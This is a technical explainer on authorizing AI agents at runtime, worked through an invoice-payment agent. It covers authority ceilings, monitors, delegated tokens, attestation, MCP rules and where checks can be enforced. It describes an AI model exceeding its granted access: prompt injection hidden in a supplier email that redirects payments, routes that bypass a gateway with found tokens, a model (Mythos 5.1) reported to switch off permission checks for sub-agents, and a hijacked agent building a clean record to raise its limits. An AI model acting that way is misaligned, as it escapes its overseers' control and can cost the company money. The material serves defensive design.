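Using events and phases to trigger fresh checks requires someone to decide which ones matter. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) offers a model for this that separates three questions: whether a relevant change has occurred, how much authority should be active now, and what evidence gathered during the work can never justify.

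Each grant fixes three things when the user issues it:

- The ceiling *B* is the set of protected effects that the grant can ever allow. Protected effects are those the company wants to control, such as payments or edits to records.
- The initial active authority *P*₀ is the part of *B* that the agent can use at the start.
- The transition envelope is a list of the kinds of change that leave the grant in force.

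As the work proceeds, the agent or the program around it may propose a different set of permissions, *P*ᵖʳᵒᵖ. The monitor always accepts a reduction. It accepts any other change only if the evidence named in the grant is present. Either way, it then computes

*P*ₜ = *P*ᵖʳᵒᵖ ∩ *B*

so anything outside the ceiling drops out. Only a new grant from the user can replace *B*.

Suppose Dana's ceiling covers reading invoices, looking up suppliers, correcting their addresses, and drafting and submitting payments of up to €5,000. The agent starts with permission for only the first two. At 10:00 it proposes adding address corrections, Dana confirms, and the monitor approves it. At 11:00 the hidden text in the Harlow email leads the agent to propose changing bank details. That effect isn't in *B*, so the intersection removes it, whatever reasons the agent gives.

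The envelope works separately from the ceiling. If a change occurs that isn't on the list, the monitor suspends the grant before the next protected action, even if that action is well within *B*. Suppose the agent's provider switches it to another model mid-morning, and the agent then tries to submit an ordinary €90 payment. Unless the grant lists a change of model, the monitor holds the payment, because Dana approved a different agent.

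This will sometimes stop harmless work. Zhang and Zhang give a formal model but no measurements, so nobody yet knows how often it would suspend a grant needlessly or how many extra approvals users would have to give.

### Six kinds of change

Zhang and Zhang sort the relevant changes into six overlapping classes. The examples here apply them to the invoice agent.

| Class | Example | Typical response |
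|---|---|---|
| Control state | A different model takes over, or someone edits the agent's instructions | Continue only if the grant lists this kind of change |
| Capability | The payments tool gains foreign transfers under the same name | Work out the possible effects again; reduce access or ask for a new grant |
| Delegation | The agent starts a sub-agent to check exchange rates | Give the sub-agent only what its part of the task needs |
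| Task or phase | The agent moves from drafting payments to submitting them | Require a decision at the boundary |
| Trust context | A sentence from a supplier's email enters the agent's long-term memory as a rule | Record where it came from; review before high-impact actions |
| Enforcement | Someone switches off the approval step or the log | Stop, and accept such changes only from outside the agent |

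Changes of phase are the easiest to overlook. For example, a coding agent might edit a program, test it on a local copy and, once the tests pass, deploy it by pushing the new version to a shared repository. The push affects other people and may be hard to undo. But a system that checks only for changes to the agent would miss the move from testing to deployment, because the model, the surrounding software and the list of tools are still the same.

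An invoice agent reads outside material all day, so the trust context needs a finer distinction than whether the agent has read any. Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that may inform a decision from sources that may grant authority. An invoice can supply an amount, and the company's directory can supply evidence of the payee's identity, but neither can approve an extra payment. The distinction must still apply after the agent saves what it has read. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) notes that permission to store something doesn't determine what it may influence later.

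Simpler rules handle some of these classes. A company could fingerprint the agent's entire state and cancel the grant when it changes, but this would reject many harmless updates. It could cancel the grant only when the list of tools changes, but this would miss a new phase, a poisoned memory or a disabled log. Asking the user before every protected action would catch more but would constantly interrupt them.

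The six classes have no obvious place for changes in the outside world. Shajari describes a trading agent that passed its evaluation under certain assumptions about market volatility. When the market is then severely disrupted, the test results are still genuine but no longer apply, so Shajari's system might lower the agent's limits or allow it only to make recommendations. Shajari has tested this in a single trading prototype, but the idea is still worth adopting. A grant should record the conditions under which the agent was tested, alongside the permitted changes.

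### What the ceiling guarantees

Zhang and Zhang prove that changes to an agent can't extend its effects beyond what users granted. Let Req(*a*) be the protected effects that the monitor identifies in action *a* before it runs. Let Eff(*S*ₜ, *a*) be the effects that *a* actually has when the agent and its surroundings are in state *S*ₜ. The theorem makes four assumptions:

1. Protected effects occur only through actions that the monitor admits.
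2. For every admitted action, Eff(*S*ₜ, *a*) ⊆ Req(*a*).
3. All active authority, including any that the agent passes to sub-agents, lies within a ceiling issued by a user.
4. The agent can't alter the monitor.

Under these assumptions, every protected effect lies within at least one user-issued ceiling, however often the agent changes.

The proof is short. Take any protected effect. By assumption 1, it came from an action *a* that the monitor admitted under some grant. The monitor admits an action only if Req(*a*) ⊆ *P*ₜ, and assumption 4 means that it really applied this rule. Adding assumptions 2 and 3 gives

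Eff(*S*ₜ, *a*) ⊆ Req(*a*) ⊆ *P*ₜ ⊆ *B*

so the effect is in *B*. ∎

Most of the difficulty is in making the assumptions true. The first is that the monitor covers every route to a protected effect. A gateway in front of the agent's official tools is not enough if the agent can also find a token in a file and use it to call the hosting provider directly.

The second requires the monitor to determine what each request will do. It has to translate "submit draft 4471" into "pay €2,310 to this account", and work out whether "edit supplier record" means an address correction or a change of bank details. Zhang and Zhang show what happens when the monitor's information is out of date. An agent has permission to run tests on a local machine. The program around it loads a new network tool without notifying the monitor, and the agent then runs the tests in a way that sends their output to an outside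 server. The monitor detects only a local test and correctly applies its rule, but data leaves the machine, and the agent can repeat this any number of times.

Under the third assumption, authority can only stay the same or shrink as it passes down a chain of sub-agents. The fourth rules out any design in which the agent can edit the policy, the stored grants or the log, or switch off permission checks. Mythos 5.1 switched off permission checks for sub-agents on very rare occasions.

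Even if all four hold, the theorem doesn't establish that the agent is still the one Dana approved, which the envelope is meant to establish, or that an action serves her purpose. Paying Harlow Paper's inflated invoice in full, for example, would be inside *B*. Permitted effects can still combine into a leak, as with the support agent that emailed out customer records. The theorem also guarantees very little if the ceiling is set too high, and Zhang and Zhang offer no general method for setting it.

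### Why a good record cannot raise the ceiling

Companies often want to give an agent more freedom as it builds a good record. Suppose Dana's employer automatically raises the agent's payment limit from €5,000 to €20,000 after 100 payments without a complaint, and to €100,000 after 1,000. An attacker who controls the agent can have it pay small, genuine invoices until the limit reaches €100,000, so the effective limit against this attacker is €100,000 from the first day.

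Zhang and Zhang make the general point that if evidence moves an agent through a series of ceilings *B*₁ ⊆ *B*₂ ⊆ … ⊆ *B*ₖ, and the agent can produce the evidence for every step, the system guarantees only the widest ceiling, *B*ₖ. Test results, error rates and task histories often come from the same session that would gain the extra access. They also measure skill at the task rather than resistance to manipulation, and an agent that is excellent at bookkeeping can still follow an instruction hidden in an invoice.

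Such evidence is useful below the ceiling. If the agent fakes it, *P*ₜ can rise no higher than *B*, which the user has already accepted. A company can therefore use a trust score to decide how much of *B* is active without relying on it to stop an attacker. If the company wants a firm limit below *B*, at least one condition has to be outside the agent's control, such as a person's signature, an independent evaluation or attestation by an outside service.

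Dana's employer can study the record of 10,000 correctly paid invoices and issue a new grant with a higher ceiling. The rule forbids only an automatic increase. Authority below the ceiling tends to grow, because evidence accumulates and nothing forces the agent to give access back. Zhang and Zhang suggest dropping permissions that the agent hasn't used for a set number of steps or since the last change of phase.

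### Copies, replacements and rollbacks

A ceiling on each agent doesn't limit what several copies can do together. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may spend 100 units. It produces two successors that each pass every individual check and inherit its grant, so together they can spend 200. The paper is mainly about agents that rewrite their own code, but an ordinary company could have the same problem if it starts a second copy of an agent to clear a backlog.

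Their solution keeps one ledger, outside the agents, for the whole family. Let *G* be the original budget, *c* the amount that all versions have spent so far, and *b*ᵢ the amount still available to live copy *i*. The ledger enforces

*c* + Σ*b*ᵢ ≤ *G*

Suppose the invoice agent has spent €8,000 of its €20,000 daily ceiling when the company splits the agent into two copies. The copies might receive limits of €7,000 and €5,000, which add up to the €12,000 remaining. If each copy inherited the full €12,000, total spending that day could reach €32,000.

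The other rules follow from treating authority as something that agents hand over and never duplicate:

- When a new version replaces an old one, the ledger retires the old version and activates the new one in a single transaction. If it did this in two steps, a crash in between could leave both able to pay.
- When a company splits an agent, the original retires and its copies share what it had left.
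- When a company rolls back to earlier code, the restored agent gets a new identity and needs fresh approval. Its files may be identical to this morning's, but the money it spent since then is still gone.
- When someone revokes an ancestor's authority, all its descendants lose theirs. A copy that was offline at the time finds out at its next protected request.

A new version also can't approve itself. The ledger requires evidence from a party that the new version doesn't control, so a second process that it runs doesn't count.

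Zhu and Wang's prototype gave the expected answer in all 32 test cases through each of two interfaces and passed 16 simulated crash tests. These tests show that the program follows its own rules. The prototype can't merge two agents into one. It also doesn't authenticate callers or verify digital signatures, so a company would have to add both.

### Sorting the invoice agent's actions

The Coalition for Secure AI classifies uses of agents by the agent's capability and by the risk of what it can access. This classification is a starting point for deciding how much runtime checking an agent needs.

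| Capability and risk | Example | Required controls |
|---|---|---|
| Low capability, low risk | Answering public questions | Narrow, short-lived accounts; registration; basic logs |
| High capability, low risk | Internal automation with low-impact data | Short-lived, narrow tokens; detection of unusual access |
| Low capability, high risk | Read-only access to sensitive data | Attestation of the environment; credentials for one task; strict limits on data |
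| High capability, high risk | Finance, system administration, personal data | All identity controls, including delegation records, continuous evaluation and human approval |

The coalition puts its own invoice agent at level 3 of 5 on its autonomy scale, which counts as high capability. Since the agent also handles money, it belongs in the bottom row. But this classifies the agent as a whole, and treating a mailbox search like a payment would waste effort. A builder can refine the result by sorting individual actions:

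1. List actions by their effects. One tool may need several entries, as the supplier editor does.
2. For each effect, write down the worst plausible result and who would bear it.
3. Find out whether someone can undo it through the route the agent uses, and for how long. The agent at PocketOS used a route with no undo period.
4. Choose the check. Harmless or easily reversed effects need only a quick automatic one. Serious effects need a full decision, and if they are also irreversible, the coalition recommends human approval or another additional control.
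5. List the changes that cancel an earlier decision, using the six classes and the conditions under which the company tested the agent.
6. Give the strictest treatment to anything nobody has sorted yet.

For Dana's agent, the result might look like this.

| Action | Worst result and way back | Check | What cancels the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoices and supplier records | Little direct harm inside the company | Automatic check of scope | End of the task; Dana's account locked |
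| Draft a payment | A wrong draft, which Dana can delete | Automatic check of scope | The same |
| Correct a supplier's address | Misdirected post; reversible if the old address is on file | Temporary permission for one record | Correction finished |
| Pay up to €5,000 to a supplier on file | Lost money, often hard to recover | Full decision on amount, account and remaining daily balance | New bank details, model, tool version or limit |
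| Pay more than €5,000 | A larger loss | A person approves the exact draft | Any change to the draft |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Redirected payments until someone notices | Outside the ceiling; an employee confirms with the supplier | Not applicable |

The coalition's sample rule permits a payment if the amount is at most €5,000 (the rule itself gives no currency), the supplier is on an approved list and a risk score is below 70. The fraudulent Harlow payment meets the first two conditions, so only the risk score could block it. The table adds a check on the account itself and prevents the agent from changing the account. The coalition's version also limits what the agent can change, giving it read-only access to purchase orders and write access only to the payments system.

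*Loop Engineering* (2026) describes coding agents in production. A person approves one exact version of a plan and later one exact version of the code for testing, and the agents cannot write to production data on their own authority. Following this practice, Dana approves a particular amount to a particular account number, so a draft that changes after she has seen it needs her approval again.

On the morning with fourteen invoices, the agent makes 57 calls, of which 29 only read something, 14 create drafts and 14 submit payments. The full decision applies to the 14 that submit payments. If the decision point fails, the coalition requires gateways for such an agent to block its requests and either fall back to human approval or stop the agent.

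## Issuing credentials for one task and passing them to sub-agents and services

As the PocketOS case showed, a service can't enforce a limit that isn't built into the token, so a builder has to put the limits into the credentials, starting with whose name they carry.

### Giving the agent its own identity

The quickest way to get an agent working is to give it Dana's password or a copy of her token. NIST describes this as a common pattern and objects that it destroys accountability, since the payments server can't distinguish Dana's requests from her agent's. An agent that runs under her account on her own laptop has the same problem, even if she never shares a password. It can access everything she can, and the company can't block it without locking her out too.

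For agents inside a company, NIST points to SPIFFE (the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), an open standard that gives each running program a name and a short-lived credential to go with it. A newer IETF effort called WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) builds on it. Following an example from the Coalition for Secure AI, Dana's employer might name its agent `spiffe://employer/agents/roles/invoice-agent`. The first part is the trust domain, a group of systems under common control, and the rest is the agent's role. In SPIRE, a widely used open-source implementation, the agent gets its credential like this:

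1. An administrator registers a rule, for example that any program started from a certain software image on certain machines is the invoice agent.
2. When the agent's program starts, it asks an identity service on the same machine for a credential. It doesn't present a password.
3. The identity service asks the operating system which program is calling and compares the answer with the rule.
4. If they match, it supplies a certificate or signed token that expires soon. The program uses this to authenticate to other services and renews it before it runs out.

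The company no longer has to store a secret for the agent's first login, and it can identify the agent in its logs. But the rule identifies a program, so an agent that has just read the fraudulent Harlow email keeps the same identity. Code that a coding agent writes and runs in the same container will usually match the rule too, so that code should run somewhere else, under a different identity or none.

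The coalition recommends a stable identity for the agent and a separate one for each running copy. It also describes a "crew" arrangement, in which collaborating agents share one service account with a group label. This is convenient, but elsewhere the coalition criticises shared accounts.

With its own identity, the agent has two sets of permissions, its own and those it borrows from Dana. In the coalition's invoice example, gateways enforce both, so a request succeeds only if it lies in

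*P*(agent) ∩ *P*(Dana)

If Dana is promoted and may now approve €50,000, her agent's limit stays at €5,000.

Consumers are harder to protect because a shop has no control over its customers' agents. NIST warns that a shop may also struggle to tell an agent from a person if the customer has given the agent a password. The FIDO Alliance, which develops standards for logging in without passwords, is looking at authenticators for agents, but that work is at an early stage.

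### What attestation can show about code and models

Attestation is signed evidence of which software is running and where. The strongest version the coalition describes uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that shields its contents from the rest of the machine.

1. The agent's code runs in the protected area, and the processor computes a fingerprint of it, known as a measurement.
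2. The protected area creates a pair of keys and produces a statement that ties them to the measurement.
3. An attestation service checks the statement and issues a short-lived credential.
4. The payments server verifies this credential before it grants access.

The service can compare the measurement with the coalition's signed record of approved code and model. If the record is missing or doesn't match, the coalition would block the agent from high-impact actions and start revoking its access.

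If the company runs an open-weight model on its own hardware, the fingerprint can cover the model too. But Dana's agent, like most, sends text to a model on a provider's servers, which the company can't measure, so attestation covers only the program that sends the text. The provider's reply may include a model name, but the company can't verify it. The fingerprint wouldn't change if the provider updated the model, or if a safety filter passed the request to an older one, as happens with Fable 5.2. To confirm which model ran, the company would need the provider to run the model in attested hardware and supply the signed measurement.

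Even complete attestation of a model does not cover what the model reads afterwards. The code and weights do not change when the agent opens the Harlow email.

### Making the token short-lived and single-purpose

Once identity is established, the authorization server can issue a token. The simplest improvement is to shorten the token's lifetime, so that a thief can make fewer calls with it. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends short-lived access tokens, and the coalition suggests seconds to minutes for delegated ones. The protocol also requires authorization servers to rotate refresh tokens for public clients, which are programs such as desktop apps that can't store a secret securely. Each refresh token then works only once, so if a thief and the real client both use the same one, the server can detect the second use.

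The token should also work at only one service, as MCP already requires, and the payments server must not forward it to the company's finance system. Otherwise, one stolen token could give access to both.

Neither measure stops a thief from using the token at the right service before it expires. DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) does so by tying the token to a cryptographic key:

1. The client creates a private key, which it keeps, and a matching public key.
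2. When it requests a token, it signs a short proof with the private key. The authorization server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token.
3. With every call, the client signs a new proof that covers the HTTP method, the service's address, the time and the token.
4. The service checks the signature and compares the key with the fingerprint.

A thief who has only the token can't produce the signed proof that DPoP requires with each request. NIST expects DPoP to prevent many kinds of token theft, though an intruder who controls the client's machine may be able to copy the key or have the client sign for them. The proof doesn't cover the body of the request. In MCP, tool calls go to the same address by the same method, with their arguments in the body, so a proof for a supplier lookup looks much like a proof for a payment. The client will also sign a proof for any call the model chooses,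 even if the call is a mistake.

### One payment instead of all payments

An ordinary scope for Dana's agent might read `payments.submit`. It covers every draft, payee and amount that the payments server accepts. Rich Authorization Requests (RAR), an OAuth extension, lets the client ask for something more specific by sending structured data in a field called `authorization_details`. For a genuine Harlow invoice, it might contain:

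```json
[{
  "type": "invoice_payment",
  "actions": ["submit"],
  "identifier": "draft-4471",
  "amount": "2310.00",
  "currency": "EUR",
  "payee": "Harlow Paper",
  "account": "HARLOW-ACCOUNT-ON-FILE"
}]
```

In a real request, the last field would hold the full account number, because a token that named only the supplier would still authorize the payment if the account in the supplier's record were later changed. The authorization server can also show these details to Dana, so she approves a payment of €2,310 to Harlow Paper rather than permission to submit payments in general.

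A misdirected agent could lose far more with the `payments.submit` token than with the structured token. If the limit is €5,000 per payment and €20,000 remains in the daily ceiling, the `payments.submit` token would let it send four payments of €5,000 to a dishonest supplier on file. With the structured token, it could lose at most €2,310, provided the payments server accepts each draft only once.

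RAR supplies a general format, but each service has to define and enforce its own payment fields. Sending `account` to a payments server that ignores it adds no protection. The authorization server also needs a reason to approve the values, because an agent compromised by prompt injection can request a narrowly scoped token for a fraudulent payment.

### Passing authority to a sub-agent

Suppose the invoice agent hands draft 4471 to a sub-agent that specialises in payments. It could simply pass on its own token, but then the payments server wouldn't know that the sub-agent existed. Token exchange, published as RFC 8693, provides a better way. The sub-agent sends the authorization server two credentials:

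- The subject token shows whose authority it wants to use. Here it is the invoice agent's token, which names Dana.
- The actor token shows who will use that authority. Here it is the sub-agent's own SPIFFE credential.

If the company's rules allow the combination, the authorization server issues a new token with Dana in the `sub` (subject) field and the sub-agent in the `act` (actor) field. The invoice agent appears in a second `act` field nested inside the first. The coalition prefers this to impersonation, in which the new token would name only Dana.

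The whole chain might look like this. The lifetimes are illustrative.

| | Invoice agent's token | Sub-agent's token | Token inside the payments system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Dana | Dana | Dana |
| Actor | Invoice agent | Payment sub-agent, then invoice agent | Depends on an extension described below |
| Accepted by | The company's tool gateway | The payments server | The company's internal payment programs |
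| Permits | Reading invoices; drafting payments; submitting up to €5,000 to suppliers on file | Submitting draft 4471, for €2,310 to Harlow Paper's account | Paying €2,310 to that account |
| Lifetime | 15 minutes | 2 minutes | 30 seconds |

If *P*₁, *P*₂ and *P*₃ are the permissions in the three tokens, the chain should satisfy *P*₁ ⊇ *P*₂ ⊇ *P*₃. The coalition says scope should narrow at each hop and must never exceed what the delegating party can do. Token exchange defines how to ask for a new token but leaves its scope to the authorization server's rules, so it doesn't guarantee this narrowing.

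RFC 8693 also requires a service to base access decisions only on the subject and the current actor, and the nested names of earlier actors are informational. The payments server can log that the invoice agent started the chain, but it shouldn't refuse a payment for that reason. The authorization server has to apply any such rule before it issues the token.

The authorization server can also limit the depth of a delegation chain when it exchanges tokens. The coalition recommends that each organisation set a maximum for the chains it controls. With a maximum of two, the server would count the invoice agent and the sub-agent and refuse an exchange for a third agent. This works only if every handover goes through an exchange. If the sub-agent copies its token to a helper, the server still counts two agents, although DPoP would prevent the helper from using the token without the sub-agent's key.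 The coalition accepts that when an outside company's agent joins the chain, the organisation can limit only the scope and lifetime of the credentials it passes on.

The coalition also wants a revocation anywhere in the chain to invalidate everything below it. The authorization server therefore needs a record of which token came from which, so it can find the descendants of a withdrawn grant and refuse further exchanges. Services that check self-contained tokens still need a separate signal that a token has been revoked.

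Without that signal, the sub-agent can keep its authority after its token expires. Suppose the sub-agent receives its 2-minute token just before someone revokes Dana's grant, and exchanges it for a 30-second internal token just before it expires. If nobody checks for revocation at that second exchange, the sub-agent keeps its authority for 2 minutes 30 seconds, the sum of the two lifetimes. A rule that no token may expire later than its parent would reduce this to 2 minutes.

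### Carrying the details through internal systems

The payments server may pass the order to several internal programs, such as a ledger and a bank connector. If each one trusts any caller on the internal network, an intruder there could raise the amount or start a payment that nobody requested. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) proposes a short-lived signed token that carries the details of one transaction from program to program.

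1. The sub-agent calls the payments gateway with its access token.
2. The gateway looks up draft 4471 and sends a transaction token service the access token, the purpose and the payment details.
3. The service checks the gateway's identity and the access token. It then issues a signed token with a unique transaction number, Dana's identifier, the purpose and the details.
4. The gateway sends this token to the ledger, which forwards it unchanged to the bank connector. Each program verifies it and can compare the order it received with the signed details.

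Here, the service must reject any request for more scope than the access token carries, and any request where it can't determine that scope. But internal systems may describe permissions quite differently from external ones, so someone has to decide whether `ledger.debit` is narrower than `payments.submit`. A mistake in that mapping would widen access even though every check passed.

A Transaction Token may outlive the access token behind it if the service's policy allows. A program can also exchange a Transaction Token for a replacement that expires later, but the replacement can't permit more. The sample token in the draft lasts six minutes. If a service allowed three replacements, each requested just before the last token expired, the authority could last about 24 minutes. Tulshibagwale and colleagues therefore recommend limiting replacements. Checking whether someone has revoked the original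 access token is optional, but worth requiring for payments.

Transaction Tokens don't prevent replay by themselves. A program can record the transaction numbers it has seen and reject repeats, but this is difficult when several copies of the program share no memory. The payments system still needs to mark a draft as paid.

The draft also allows an internal program to start a transaction without an incoming token. The program may name the user in an unsigned data object, so the token service has to rely on its rules about which programs may do this. Those rules shouldn't allow the agent's program to do it, because a misdirected agent could name any employee.

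The basic Transaction Token design has fields for the user and the program that requested the token, but none for an agent. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes an extension that keeps the user in `sub` and puts the agent in `act`. The extension needs no new kind of token, which should make it easier to add to a system that already uses Transaction Tokens.

The signature protects the payment details only after the token service signs them. If the gateway submits an attacker's account number for signing, every later program will receive that number unchanged.

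### Crossing into another company's service

Transaction Tokens are valid only within one trust domain. Suppose Dana's employer uses an outside company for payments, and staff sign in to it through the employer's identity provider, the system that handles single sign-on. In the ordinary OAuth flow, the agent's program would connect directly to the payments company, and the employer's identity provider wouldn't see the connection. The proposal by Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, routes it through the identity provider:

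1. Dana signs in, and the agent's program receives a signed statement of her identity.
2. The program takes this statement to the identity provider and asks for a grant addressed to the payments company. The identity provider applies the employer's rules.
3. The program presents the grant to the payments company's authorization server. This server finds Dana's account, applies its own rules and issues an access token.
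4. The program calls the payments service with that token.

The employer can see and control in one place which applications connect to which. The grant can carry the same structured payment details as RAR, and the payments company may allow less than the grant specifies. The program can't reuse the grant at a third company and needs a new one for each hop.

MCP's Enterprise-Managed Authorization uses this approach, which the industry calls Cross-App Access. The employer's rules matter more here because Dana no longer sees a consent screen where she might object. The identity provider can still require a recent login before it issues a grant, which would be reasonable for payments. A recent login shows that Dana was present, but not that she has seen the agent's plan.

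The proposal leaves a serious gap for agents. A request may include an actor token, but Parecki and colleagues don't define how the identity provider should check it or whether the grant should name the actor. They warn that a program could combine Dana's valid identity with an unrelated actor token and so overstate what the actor may do. They also point out that the client program's identity can't substitute for the actor's. Until an extension defines these rules, the payments company may know that Dana's bookkeeping software is calling but not which agent made the decision.

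A short-lived grant can also lead to a long-lived access token. In the draft's examples, the grant lasts 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, while one of the access tokens issued in return lasts 24 hours. These figures are only illustrations, but the payments company sets the access token's lifetime, so the employer should ask what it is. The employer should also check that DPoP took effect, because an identity provider might ignore the proof and return an unbound grant. The program can detect this only by looking inside the grant.

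The OpenID Foundation's *New whitepaper tackles AI agent identity challenges* (2025) concluded that existing standards worked well for agents inside a single organisation but weren't designed for recursive delegation or for trust across several domains. The newer drafts address part of that problem, but the actor is still undefined.

### MCP's current rules and the state of the drafts

The July 2026 revision of MCP contains the current authorization rules. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, stresses that an MCP deployment is rarely a simple arrangement between a user and an application, and many of the rules concern mix-ups between the various parties. Besides restricting where a token works, the specification sets these:

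| Rule | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Clients must use PKCE, the scrambled secret from Dana's first login | A thief redeeming a stolen login code |
| Clients must compare the authorization server's identifier, when the response includes it, with the one they expected | A malicious authorization server obtaining a code meant for an honest one |
| Proxy servers with one fixed client ID must get consent for each dynamically registered client | An attacker's client benefiting from consent that the user gave to another |

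Under the Model Context Protocol, authorization servers *should* include their identifier in responses, and a future revision is expected to require it. Clients must already reject a response without an identifier if the server has advertised that it sends one.

These rules apply only where a server uses MCP's optional authorization. The specification builds on neither DPoP nor RAR, and its clients send plain bearer tokens. A server may base the required scopes on a call's arguments, so it could require a special scope for payments above €5,000. But that scope wouldn't be tied to one draft, and the client would keep it after a step-up. Enterprise-Managed Authorization needs explicit client support and is never active by default.

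The main software kits supported the July revision on the day of its release. According to the Model Context Protocol, moving to the revision takes some work, so a buyer should ask which revision a product implements.

The other mechanisms are at different stages. An IETF draft expires after six months unless its authors replace it, and it can change until the IETF publishes it as a standard.

| Mechanism | Status |
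|---|---|
| Token exchange (RFC 8693) | Published in January 2020 |
| Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396) and DPoP (RFC 9449) | Published in 2023 |
| Transaction Tokens | Draft 11, 30 July 2026; the working group has reached consensus and plans to submit it for final review in December 2026 |
| Identity Assertion grant | Working-group draft 04, 21 May 2026, with an expiry date of 22 November 2026 |
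| Transaction Tokens For Agents | One author's proposal, May 2026, with an expiry date of 23 November 2026 |
| WIMSE architecture | Working-group draft 08, 6 July 2026 |

Builders can rely on the stable specifications for token exchange, RAR and DPoP. Transaction Tokens are close to finished. The Identity Assertion grant already has users through MCP, but its treatment of agents could still change, so implementers should check for a revision later than May.

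### Authority that the agent acquires along the way

So far, every permission has come from Dana or her employer, but an agent can also obtain new ones while doing its job. Suppose a supplier publishes its invoices on a website with free registration, and the company's rules let the agent register. The website returns a key that can both download invoices and place orders. The agent can now order goods, although nobody decided that it should be able to.

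Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, argue that permission to acquire something shouldn't automatically include permission to use it. In their main example, a task is allowed to spend $20 on one isolated, read-only cloud computer. The price, order and delivery are all correct, but the computer arrives with administrator rights and access to outside networks. An identical order might deliver a computer with only the intended rights. A monitor that has access only to the order must treat both cases the same way, so it will either block the harmless computer or admit the dangerous one.

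Their remedy puts three stages between delivery and use:

1. A broker places the new resource in quarantine. The agent never receives the actual key or password.
2. A component called a resolver asks the provider what the resource can really do.
3. A monitor compares those abilities with the current limits. If they fit, the agent receives a handle, which it can use only through the broker.

Each later use needs a new single-use permit. In the invoice example, the resolver would find that the key can place orders, which is outside Dana's ceiling. The key would therefore stay in quarantine until the company obtained a replacement that could only download invoices.

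The limits apply to the combined resources of the agent and its descendants. A company might allow an agent to read confidential data or to publish on the internet, but not both. The rule *E* must be downward closed, meaning that if it allows a collection of resources *G*, it also allows every smaller collection *G*′ ⊆ *G*. Giving up a resource therefore never breaks the rule. Zhu and Wang also consider an agent that uses four aliases to register four free workers when the rule allows one. Their system traces the aliases to a common owner and counts them together. A refund doesn't reset the count, because the agent may have kept the key.

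In tests, the rules accepted all 20 harmless sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In 18 more cases, an MCP client asked to start containers (isolated software environments). Both legitimate cases succeeded, and none of the 16 unsafe cases caused an unauthorized start request. Zhu and Wang wrote these cases in advance and ran them on local systems, so the results are good evidence that the prototype follows its rules. They don't show how well a resolver would handle a commercial cloud provider's complicated and frequently changing permissions.

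The resolver has to recognize every permission that matters and treat anything unknown as dangerous. Each provider needs its own resolver, so this will probably be the most expensive part to build. The broker also has to sit between the agent and every new resource, and it wouldn't help with an old token that the agent finds in a file. The design also doesn't cover ordinary tool installation, unless it creates an account, a credential or something similar. If the agent only connects to a new MCP server, the company should treat that as a capability change and review the grant.

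### A valid token for the wrong payment

Suppose Dana's employer has built all of this, and the agent receives a new fraudulent email. The email contains an invoice for €2,310 in Harlow Paper's name, and hidden instructions for the agent to use the bank account printed on the invoice and leave the supplier's record unchanged.

The agent has a genuine SPIFFE identity, and attestation confirms that its code is unchanged. It drafts the payment and requests a two-minute token, tied to the right key, for exactly €2,310 to the attacker's account. The sub-agent exchanges the token correctly, with Dana as the subject. Inside the payments system, a Transaction Token protects the attacker's account number from alteration. The log then accurately records who paid whom.

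The employer can stop this if the authorization server compares the requested account with the supplier directory before it issues the token. The account doesn't match, so the server refuses. The server has to read the directory itself, because the agent may repeat what it read in the invoice.

The attacker could instead be a supplier already on file that bills for paper it never delivered. The account would then match, so someone would have to catch the fraud by comparing the invoice with a purchase order or delivery record. No field in the token can replace that check. The narrow token still limits the loss to one invoice, unless the authorization server approves every request automatically. In that case, the agent can keep obtaining narrow tokens until it reaches the daily ceiling.

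## Checking each tool call before it runs

The authorization server could catch the attacker's account number if it issued a token for a single payment, but the usual MCP token covers every payment. An agent with that token can submit either the correct draft or the one with the attacker's account number, so the last chance to catch the wrong one is when the agent makes the call.

### Where the enforcement point can sit

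According to *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026), a useful check covers the operation that would actually run, the authenticated caller, the exact resource and the facts relevant to permission. No single location provides clear information about all four.

| Location | What a check there can see | How a call can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent's software | The user's request, the conversation so far, and every tool, including built-in ones | An intruder who controls the software disables the check; a script that the agent writes makes its own network requests |
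| At a gateway in front of the tools | The tool's name, its arguments and the caller's token, for every agent behind the gateway | The agent uses a built-in tool, or calls the service directly with a token it has found |
| At the service | The stored details of the draft, and every request the service receives | The service has a second entrance without the check; the harm happens at another service |

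*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker built in two forms. The library form goes inside the agent's program, takes a few lines of code to add, and covers built-in tools. The proxy form sits between the agent and its MCP servers. It requires no changes to the agent, but it misses any built-in tool that doesn't go through MCP, as is often the case with a coding agent's command line.

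An attacker who controls the agent's software can tamper with any check that runs inside it. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) runs its checks in the same process as the agent, so its threat model excludes attackers who already control that process. A gateway is harder to tamper with, but it can stop only the calls that reach it. The PocketOS deletion, for example, went straight to the hosting provider. A company can close this gap by making sure that only the gateway holds credentials the service accepts.

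The service can look up what draft 4471 contains. But it has no record that Dana asked the agent to process invoices, or that the agent has just read a suspicious email, unless someone sends it that information. The Coalition for Secure AI requires checks at every hop and again at the final tool, API or data system, because with a single check at the first gateway, a later component could still be tricked into misusing its own permissions (the "confused deputy" problem). If a company can build only one check on payments, it should build that check into the payments service, because every payment has to reach it.

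### AuthZEN: a common format for the question

The enforcement point and the decision point often come from different suppliers, so they need a shared format. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026) defines one. The specification became final in January 2026 and is usually called AuthZEN, after the OpenID working group that produced it.

A request has up to four parts. The subject is the person or program requesting access. The action has a name and may have parameters. The resource is what the action affects. An optional context gives circumstances such as the time. The decision point returns true or false and can add reasons, including one for administrators and a vaguer one for users. Keeping these reasons separate is useful with agents because a hijacked agent could learn from a detailed refusal which argument to change.

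The specification leaves the rules and most of the fact-gathering to whoever builds the system. It also allows only one subject, so a company has to decide how to represent Dana and her agent together.

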